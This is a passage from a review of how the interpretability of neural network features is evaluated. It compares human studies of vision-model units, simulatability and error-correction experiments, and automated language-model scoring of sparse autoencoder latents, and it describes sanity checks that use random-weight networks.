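| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Two of the six models learned from category labels, and the other four learned from images alone or from images with captions. The two supervised models score highest on localizability, plausibility and agreement, and these measures correlate at 0.80 to 0.84 across the six models. Because pointing and writing are different tasks, the correlation is fairly good evidence that the measures have something in common. Higher accuracy did not go with higher interpretability among these newer models either, which extends the earlier finding about scale.

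Ranking the models by people's confidence gives a different order. People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement, and the Spearman correlation between localizability and confidence in the table is only 0.09. Zimmermann and colleagues had found that confident answers were usually more accurate when the explanations were photographs, but hardly more accurate when they were synthetic images. Asking people how well they understand each model could therefore put DINOv2 first, even though it could come last when they are tested.

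Even the agreement between pointing and describing depends somewhat on how the clicks are scored. Colin and colleagues scored them against an attribution map, which might not be accurate. When they scored the same clicks against a map from another method, ViT-B stayed first but ViT-S fell from second to fourth. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.71.

The studies also differ on which features people find easy. Colin and colleagues found that models whose latents were active in small parts of an image scored higher on all three measures. Zimmermann and colleagues expected something similar for single units, but found almost no relationship between a unit's score and how sharply its activity stood out from its surroundings. Asking people to click on a location favours features confined to a small area, but this can't be the whole explanation, because compact latents also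 received better descriptions. The studies also measured compactness differently, and Colin and colleagues compared whole models, while Zimmermann and colleagues compared units within a model.

### Simulating a model and answering "what if"

Prediction tasks can differ in how much understanding they require. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the yes-or-no outputs of decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks with a single hidden layer of three units. This tests what Lipton calls simulatability. People then had to say what the output would be if one input value changed slightly. For the regressions and networks, they could see their earlier calculations but had no spaces to redo them. Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check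 and said they had tried their best.

| Model | Simulate | "What if" | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |

Decision trees were clearly the easiest on both the simulation and "what if" tasks. Logistic regression clearly beat the neural network on "what if", where people did no better than chance with the network, but its lead on simulation was not statistically significant. This is probably because the simulation task broke every calculation into simple steps and presented both models in almost the same format. Someone could fill in the blanks for a neural network correctly without any sense of how its output depended on its input. Doing so could take more than half an hour, so a test with a time limit might have shown a clearer difference between the models.

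This is weak evidence that the tasks disagree, because the order of the three models is the same on both. Logistic regression's lead grew only from 3.9 to 8.6 percentage points. If we treat all the answers as independent, that increase is about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The study does show that a task can fail to detect a difference between two models.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

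In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found a clearer conflict in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients (the "clear" versions) or did not (the "black-box" versions). All versions made the same predictions for typical apartments, so only the model's presentation could affect how people responded.

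In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. They guessed most accurately with the clear two-feature model. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than the eight-feature black box's, although they would have done better on average by copying the model. In the first experiment, they even said they were more confident in the clear model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

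The final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Each bathroom added $350,000 to the model's prediction, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the predicted price was much too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Prediction and error correction therefore rank the presentations differently. People were best at predicting the clear two-feature model, but they corrected the black boxes more. Transparency did not always help with prediction, because people were worst at predicting the clear eight-feature model.

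Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor error correction. The coefficients may have distracted people from the unusual apartment, and a good guess of the model's high price may have pulled their own estimate upwards. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of the clear versions disappeared. In the fourth, people did not guess the model's prediction, and the disadvantage returned. It largely disappeared again when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. This favours distraction as an explanation, since the disadvantage appeared even when people had not guessed the model's price first.

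A pilot for the third experiment suggests that understanding a model can also make people think more like it. After seeing the clear two-feature model on a few apartments, people gave estimates for new apartments that were closer to its predictions, even before seeing them. This would help when the model is right, but could make its mistakes harder to notice. The experiments used only one kind of model, and the participants were members of the public, so a specialist looking for faults might benefit more from seeing the coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves used the coefficients to choose apartments where the model would fail.

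### Preferences that change with the task

Which explanation people prefer also depends on what they are doing. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's explanation of whether the fat content exceeded some percentage. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When people had to predict the AI's decision, 62% preferred the AI that gave examples. When a different group made the decision themselves with the AI's advice, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients.

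The preferred explanation was also less useful for catching errors. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who saw examples answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw ingredients. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanations, so a test that averaged over all answers would not have shown this difference.

Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because a person can't predict an AI without studying its explanation, but can make a decision while barely looking at it. Ingredient lists took more effort to understand, so people making real decisions may have skipped that effort and trusted the AI. In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people made the decisions while describing their thoughts aloud, which probably forced them to pay attention. Eight of them preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction task.

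Preference can also conflict with the assumption that simpler explanations are better. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) distinguish a model's comprehensibility, meaning how accurately people can apply it, from its plausibility, meaning how likely they are to accept it. They collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules, such as two rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms, where one rule had more conditions than the other. People tended to prefer longer rules for mushrooms (Kendall's tau between length and preference was 0.37) and for the quality of life in cities (0.20), but the correlation was close to zero for traffic accidents and films.

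Some of this preference came from a misunderstanding. Each extra condition joined by "and" makes a rule apply to fewer cases, but people may read "and" as adding cases. When Fürnkranz and colleagues screened out people who made this mistake, the preference for longer rules vanished for cities but fell only to 0.28 for mushrooms. A longer rule can seem more convincing simply because it gives more reasons. If the same is true of circuits, people might find a larger circuit more satisfying even when a smaller one is easier to follow.

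### Human judgement as a gold standard

There is no single human ranking for other metrics to match. To predict what a model will do, people need to attend to how it works, but to catch its mistakes they also need to look at the case itself and know something about what the right answer would be. Preference and confidence depend on people's impressions of an explanation, and people can report both without finding out whether they have understood it.

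The ranking can depend on who is tested as well as on the task. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 100 students judged larger models more understandable than smaller ones on a familiar subject (employment conditions) but less understandable on an unfamiliar one (contact lenses). Most of the larger studies recruited members of the public online, so their rankings might not hold for engineers who know the model well.

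A human test is therefore most useful as a standard for people and tasks similar to those in the test. An automated score that reproduces the two-choice results might help someone choose units that are easy to recognise from their strongest images. To show that the score can identify models whose errors people will catch, researchers would have to give people models that make known errors and count how many of those errors they find. Colin and colleagues suggest that either the pointing task or the describing task may be enough for future comparisons, since the two agree so well. That may be reasonable for measuring how recognisable a model's features are, but neither task tests whether people can find a model's mistakes.

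## Do automated scores agree with human ratings?

A modern sparse autoencoder may have more than a million latents, too many for people to rate. Researchers therefore have language models do most of the rating and compare a small sample with human ratings. These comparisons find moderate to strong agreement about individual latents, especially when the person and the language model do the same task. They are much weaker evidence about which model people would find more interpretable, because they compare scores for individual latents rather than averages for whole models.

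### From activating text to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write and score descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAEs. It has three steps:

1. They run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and record where each latent is active.
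2. For each latent, they show a language model 40 short passages in which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked. This model, the explainer, writes a brief description of what the passages have in common.
3. They give the description and some new passages to another language model, the scorer, which predicts where the latent is active.

The third step has several versions. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues used, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent is active at each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In detection, the scorer only decides whether the latent is active anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the latent is active on those tokens. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost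 $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and at least $3,600 with simulation.

As an example of detection, suppose the description of a latent is "words for round shapes", and the scorer applies it to ten passages.

| Passage | Latent | Scorer's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a round bowl on the shelf | active | active |
| the circular rim of the crater | active | active |
| rounded pebbles on the beach | active | active |
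| a cylindrical tank | active | active |
| the eleventh round of the season | active | inactive |
| they sat in a circle | inactive | active |
| a ring-shaped island | inactive | active |
| the bank raised its rates | inactive | inactive |
| rain is likely on Monday | inactive | inactive |
| he forgot his keys | inactive | inactive |

The scorer is right about seven of the ten passages, so the detection score is 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Purity and sensitivity measure the two kinds of mistake separately. Purity is the share of a latent's active passages that fit the description, here four out of five, or 0.8. Sensitivity is the share of fitting passages in which the latent is active, here four out of six, or 0.67. A latent that responds only to round shapes but misses most of them has high purity and low sensitivity.

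### Different scores for the same description

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 descriptions of latents from Gemma 2 9B using simulation, detection, fuzzing and two methods that take less compute, surprisal and embedding scoring. Surprisal measures whether the description makes the active passages easier for a language model to predict. Embedding scoring turns the description and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures whether the active passages are closer to the description than the inactive ones.

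They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. People rated how well each description fitted at least five passages, on a four-point scale from "not related" to a full description of the active tokens. The raters judged 700 passages in all.

| Score | Spearman's rho with simulation | Spearman's rho with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 1 | 0.60 |
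| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |

With only 81 descriptions, the 95% interval around 0.69 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.79, so it isn't clear which of the first three scores agrees best with human ratings. The last two are clearly worse, yet they agree well with each other (0.79), so agreement between two automated scores is not good evidence that either agrees with people.

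Fuzzing and simulation agree because latents are inactive at almost every token, so a good simulation mostly depends on picking the right tokens. Detection depends more on picking the right passages. One latent was active on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax", and its description was "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the marked tokens were such verbs, but 0.43 on detection, because many passages where the latent is inactive also contain them. Another latent responded to web addresses that contain a query. Its description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which part of the address would activate the latent.

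A reader of these descriptions might find the first too vague and the second good enough. The score that matches this judgement depends on whether the reader wants to know the tokens or the context.

### People and language models doing the same task

According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of this research, the early simulators that Bills and colleagues tested improved with size but did not reach human performance.

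A latent can also score low because its description is poor. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed this problem by testing latents without descriptions. In their intruder test, the rater sees five passages. Four activate the latent to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, does not activate it at all. Every passage has some tokens marked, and those in the intruder are chosen at random. A latent's score is the share of trials in which the rater finds the intruder, and guessing gives 20%.

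The human raters were the authors, who tested 56 latents from four SAEs for the small language model SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time for passages with the strongest activations. Their scores and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had a Spearman correlation of 0.85. The human raters usually scored higher, so Claude was not finding obscure patterns that people would miss.

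Scores depended more on the task than on whether people or Claude did it. Human and Claude intruder scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.84, but human intruder scores correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.50 with detection. Part of the remaining gap between people and Claude is probably chance, because each latent's human score rests on 10 to 20 trials. With 15 trials and a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's.

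After the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, some of the same researchers proposed an automated measure for vision models in 2024. Paulo and Belrose built a related test for text, which uses a small embedding model to check whether a new active passage is closer to other active passages than to inactive ones. The test is fast, but its scores correlated at only 0.48 with human intruder scores. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding model gives too little weight to the tokens that activate the latent.

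### 97% agreement and a correlation of 0.74

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two figures for agreement between people and automated scoring that seem hard to reconcile. Three people studied 30 latents from two types of SAE. For each latent, they read passages that activate it, wrote a description and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it, so each person made 450 predictions. On average, these matched GPT-5-mini's predictions 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between human and automated scores was only 0.74 (0.63, 0.74 and 0.86 for the three people).

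The match rate counts predictions, while the correlation depends on differences between latents. If nearly all latents have similar scores, a few mismatches are enough to change their order. Suppose a language model and a person each make 15 predictions for ten latents and get these numbers right:

| Latent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
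| Person | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 13 |

If the human rater and the language model disagree on one passage for each of latents 1, 4, 7 and 8, they match on 146 of 150 predictions (97.3%), but the correlation between their scores is only 0.67. If the language model's scores had been spread evenly from 15 down to 6, the same four disagreements would have given a correlation of 0.98.

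Scores in the study were probably bunched in this way, since the five types of SAE that Jin and colleagues compared all averaged between 0.87 and 0.93. The high match rate is good evidence that GPT-5-mini can replace a person in making the predictions. The lower correlation is more relevant to judging which of two good latents is easier to interpret.

Automated scores can agree closely with human ratings when researchers deliberately choose latents with very different scores. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) developed an automated agent that describes what activates a latent, what the latent makes the model more likely to output, and how the two are connected. A language model rates the description of the connection from 1 to 5. Two researchers rated 40 of these descriptions without seeing the automated ratings or each other's. Their ratings correlated with the automated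 ones at 0.81 and 0.78 (Spearman), and with each other at 0.87. When the ratings were converted to pass or fail, the researchers agreed with the automated result in 95% and 92.5% of cases.

Liu and colleagues chose the 40 latents to include low, middle and high automated scores. On the larger set, which they did not select in this way, the automated ratings correlated at only 0.65 with those of a second language model. The wider range of scores among the 40 latents probably raised the human correlations, so the comparison doesn't show that the first language model's ratings agree better with people's ratings than with another language model's. The study also tested ratings of a proposed connection, so it doesn't show that people would agree with scores for predicting activations.

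### Low scores for latents that people can understand

A clear latent can get a low score because the explainer was given unhelpful examples. In one case, Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer passages from the whole range of a latent's activations. The explainer produced a vague description involving prepositions, articles and words for possession, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, little better than guessing. When the explainer got only the passages with the strongest activations, it wrote that the latent responded to descriptions of food, often leftovers. That explanation scored 0.89 on both tests.

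For another latent, using only the strongest activations led to lower scores. The resulting description, of buffers as things that separate or protect, scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. The full range of activations also included "buff" and "Buffy", and a description that covered these scored 0.95 and 0.93. On average, Paulo and colleagues got higher scores by sampling from the whole range. Neither latent changed when its description did, so the differences in scores came entirely from the descriptions.

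A latent can also be easier to understand from its effects than from the text that activates it. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model output words about reputation, but its input has no simple description and its detection score is 0.6. They also developed an intervention score, which measures how well a description fits the text the model writes when researchers artificially activate the latent. This score correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing, so latents with poor fuzzing scores tended to have effects slightly easier to describe.

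Liu and colleagues found that, among 215 latents whose input and output the agent described well, the two differed in meaning for 70.7%. For example, one latent responds to the subject of tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. A person who knew only what activates this latent would understand it only partly, however high its detection score.

### High scores for latents that miss relevant text

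The opposite mismatch, where a latent stays inactive on text that fits its description, is more serious for anyone who wants to use the latent as a detector. If the description is "harmful requests", people will expect the latent to be active on most harmful requests. Detection scores often don't test this because the inactive passages are usually random. In the example with round shapes, the scorer lost two points on passages that fitted the description but did not activate the latent. If random text had replaced those passages, the score would have risen from 0.7 to 0.9 without any change in the latent.

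With real text, a random sample of inactive passages is very unlikely to include one that fits the description. Suppose one passage in 10,000 fits, and the latent is active in half of those. A sample of 100 random inactive passages then has only about a 0.5% chance of including one that the latent missed. The detection score could easily be perfect even though the sensitivity is 0.5.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures a latent's sensitivity without using a description of the latent. A language model is given 15 passages that activate the latent and writes ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate the latent. The paper applies this method to 2,061 latents from an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B.

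Most latents had high sensitivity, but sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the automated interpretability score. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 were active on no more than a fifth. Tian and colleagues also looked at latents with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores. Most of these seemed interpretable to them, so they attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automated evaluation.

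Tian and colleagues tested whether the language model's new passages were really similar to a latent's activating examples by having people compare passages with the examples, without knowing where each passage came from. The raters judged 79% of the 62 new passages that had failed to activate the latent to be "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 passages that did activate it. They judged only one of the 62 to be unrelated. Some latents may respond to a narrower property that people can't see in the examples, but a person relying on what the examples seem to have in common would still wrongly expect those latents to be active.

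One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates instead of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a latent for words that start with S is inactive on "short" because another latent responds to that word. Training encourages this because activating one latent instead of two makes the representation sparser.

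An SAE with more latents can also look more interpretable by automated scores but less interpretable by sensitivity. Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more latents had higher automated scores. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million, and that sensitivity declined with size in all seven types of SAE. The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain because Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare latents and those that needed a long context, which removed 51% of latents at the smaller size and 79% at the larger.

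Agreement with people in the intruder test does not rule out this problem, because neither the human nor the automated score measures sensitivity. The test shows four active passages and one that does not belong with them, so the rater never sees text that fits the pattern but fails to activate the latent. The two-choice test for vision models has the same gap.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter standard to the descriptions of GPT-2 neurons published by Bills and colleagues. They tested whether a neuron was active on all the text that referred to the described concept and no other text, and whether changing the neuron affected the model's use of the concept. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the expected causal effect.

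### Comparison with human concept labels

Researchers can also compare latents with a data set's existing human labels, as Network Dissection did for neurons. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for SAEs trained on two vision models. They used photographs of birds with labels such as "striped belly", and photographs of everyday scenes with the objects labelled. For each label, they searched for up to three latents that together were active on the labelled images and inactive on the rest. The matching score measures how well the chosen latents did this, averaged over all labels.

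This score accounts for missed images, unlike a detection score based on random inactive text. But a latent can match a label for the wrong reason, as when a latent that responds to water might match a label for webbed feet. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. They checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as they should.

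The two scores were highest for SAEs of different sizes. With TopK SAEs, a common type, the matching score for birds rose as the number of latents grew to 2,048, but the score on edited images peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. For everyday scenes, the correlation between the two scores across all the SAEs was close to zero, and negative when only one latent could match each label. Klotz and colleagues recommend using both scores and choosing an SAE of moderate size.

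They did not test scores based on written descriptions, but they did compare their scores with three other automated metrics, which had trouble telling trained SAEs from untrained ones. Their two scores use the same human labels but produce different rankings, so human labels do not provide a single ranking either. The scores also give no credit to a latent that captures a real pattern nobody labelled.

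### Why agreement on latents may not carry over to models

Automated and human scores can agree well on individual latents but still disagree about which model is more interpretable. Suppose people and a language model both score four latents from each of two models.

| Latent | Model A, people | Model A, automated | Model B, people | Model B, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
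| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Within each model, the correlation between human and automated scores is 1. Over all eight latents it is 0.80, which is similar to the correlations in the better human studies. But people find model B more interpretable, while model A gets the higher automated score. The language model underrates every latent in B by 0.15, perhaps because B's latents respond to subtle features of the context that the language model tends to miss. A correlation within one model can't reveal this because a constant difference between the two sets of scores doesn't affect it.

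Something similar could happen when researchers compare models of different sizes. Bau Lab reports that Bills and colleagues' scores fell steeply as the model under study grew. Larger models may have neurons that are harder to understand, or they may use concepts that GPT-4 was worse at describing. People might have found those concepts easier or harder to describe than GPT-4 did.

The differences between SAEs are also often small compared with the disagreement between people and language models. Jin and colleagues scored 128 latents per SAE on 15 passages each, which makes 1,920 predictions. Their own type of SAE averaged 0.9239 and the next best 0.9208. That gap is about six correct predictions, while a 2.7% mismatch rate between people and the language model is about 52. The mismatches may largely cancel out, but if they slightly favoured one SAE, that would be enough to reverse the order.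 When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, the order of all five types of SAE stayed the same. The order is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one language model, but both models could differ from people in the same way.

Research on topic models, which group words that tend to occur in the same documents, is a reason for caution about automated scores. In 2009, Chang and colleagues introduced a test in which people had to find the word that did not belong in a group. The intruder test for latents is based on it. Researchers later relied heavily on automated coherence scores, which measure how closely the words in a group are associated. In 2021, Hoyle and colleagues found that one topic model could score higher than others on these measures even when human ratings did not distinguish between them.

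For SAEs, some comparisons use one automated score as the standard for another. In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) developed a score that doesn't need a language model as a judge and instead measures how differently latents respond to pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject. They compared it on 48 SAEs with existing scores from language models, which they treated as the ground truth. The two scores put 70.1% of the pairs of SAEs in the same order. After they adjusted their formula to improve the match, agreement rose to 77.3%, with a Spearman correlation of 0.71. There were no human ratings to show which order was right for the remaining pairs.

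In a direct test, people would score random latents from each SAE and researchers would compare the averages. In the intruder test, a third of latents scored above 80% and one in seven below 30%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.3. Researchers would then need nearly 600 latents from each SAE to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two SAEs' averages. At 15 trials per latent, they would have to collect about 17,000 judgements, far more than any of these studies of language models did. Zimmermann and colleagues gathered many more, 130,000 responses, for vision models.

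## Can a model score well when there is nothing learned to interpret?

Researchers can also test automated scores without human ratings by using a null model, a comparison case that has learned nothing, such as a network with random weights. A metric of how well people can understand what a network has learned should give the null model a low score, just as a faithfulness metric should give Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector a low score.

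*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment that showed a dead salmon in a brain scanner photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests and some passed by chance. The paper reproduces the effect with BERT after randomising all its weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to explain as chance, probably because even a random network's activations carry some information about which words a sentence contains.

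A trained network and a random one of the same design differ about as much in what they have learned as two such networks can. If a metric gives both the same score, there is little reason to think that a difference between its scores for two trained networks reflects what they learned. Suppose model A scores 0.85 and a random copy of it scores 0.84, while model B scores 0.80 and its random copy scores 0.70. A has the higher score, but training added only 0.01, compared with 0.10 for B. B also leads if we divide each gain by the largest possible gain (33% against 6%).

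### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on SAEs. They used five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- **Trained.** The ordinary model.
- **Initial.** The same model before any training.
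- **Randomised.** Random noise replaces every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
- **Randomised except embeddings.** As above, but the model keeps its embeddings, the trained vectors that represent each token.
- **Noise control.** The model keeps its trained weights, but fresh noise replaces the input vector of every token, so the same word has a different vector each time it occurs.

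For each SAE, 100 latents were scored by fuzzing, which measures the probability that the language model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing would score 0.5. In the largest model, the results for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

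Scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control. Because the rise also occurred in models that had learned nothing, a rise among trained models is not enough to show that larger models learn more interpretable features. Heap and colleagues suggest that scores rose because the SAEs for larger models had more latents, so each latent could be more specific.

Reconstruction accuracy followed a similar pattern, with the random versions much closer to the trained model than to the noise control. The randomised versions resembled the trained model more than the initial version did, perhaps because their weights had the same overall size as the trained model's. Fuzzing scores also did not distinguish a good SAE from a bad one. On the one-billion-parameter model, an SAE with very few latents, only four of them active at a time, reconstructed the activations much less accurately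 than the standard SAE but had similar fuzzing scores.

Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the models, and the main results held. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds on only the smallest model, where the gap between trained and random models was widest.

### Latents that respond to a single word

The latents themselves were different. One latent from a randomised model was active on the word "small" in each of its strongest examples. The language model described it as responding to "adjectives describing size". That description makes the latent sound more abstract than it is, but it is enough to pick out "small" in a new passage.

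To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens,

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four different words has an entropy of 2 bits.

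In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random versions, it was generally lower and did not rise this way. But entropy can't replace the fuzzing score, because the noise control, whose latents nobody could describe, had consistently high entropy.

Entropy and fuzzing scores are more useful together. In the random versions of the largest model, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower fuzzing scores. The trained model also had latents that scored high on both. These latents responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. The average fuzzing score doesn't show whether a model has such latents, because a latent that responds to only one word raises the average just as much.

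### Structure that a random network preserves

Heap and colleagues point out that the high scores on random networks may be partly correct. Text already has a sparse structure, since any passage contains only a few of all possible words and concepts. Suppose a layer's input is x = Dz, where z is a long list with few non-zero entries and D turns it into a shorter list of activations. Multiplying by random weights W gives

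Wx = (WD)z.

After a single multiplication by random weights, the output is still a combination of the same few causes, each with a new pattern, so an SAE may be able to find them. Small experiments suggest that random networks with non-linear steps can also increase sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer network, SAEs could represent the output more sparsely than the original vectors at the same accuracy. They leave open whether preserving or increasing sparsity matters more in random language models.

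If this account is right, the latent for "small" is easy to understand, and the fuzzing score validly measures how well a description fits a latent, but not how well we understand what training produced. Two models given the same text could both score well because of regularities in the text.

A 2023 experiment on a one-layer transformer seems to contradict these findings. Heap and colleagues say that automated scores effectively separated trained from random networks in that experiment, and note that their own smallest models also showed a gap. But the experiment's results were mixed. A human rater scored the trained network's latents higher, while the random network had the higher median on the automated score for predicting activations, because more of its latents responded to a single word. A second automated test used the same descriptions to predict which words a latent makes the model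 more likely to output. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained network and 50%, the level of guessing, for the random one. A latent's effects depend on the weights after it, which are not used to train the SAE, so a test of effects may be harder for a random network to pass.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that, in transformers that model chess games, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because a concept in text is often tied to a rare word, while a useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to any single part of the input.

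### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known patterns, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the patterns, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features behind them.

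Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds. The "frozen decoder" keeps the latents' patterns (W_dec) random throughout training. The "frozen encoder" keeps the weights that determine when each latent is active (W_enc) random, and learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The "soft-frozen decoder" can adjust its patterns, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.)

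The table gives results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single latent predicts a label, such as the sentiment of a review. The editing score comes from RAVEL, which tests whether swapping latents can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
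|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the best restricted SAE scored 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the restricted SAEs "match" the trained ones. Their headline comparison uses the best restricted SAE for each metric, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three random seeds per SAE, the other comparisons may have been too noisy to show a real difference.

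The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal, so the restricted SAEs are only partly random. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random pattern is almost at right angles to any given feature, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. But a pattern that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with that feature. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with the feature, probing accuracy fell to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

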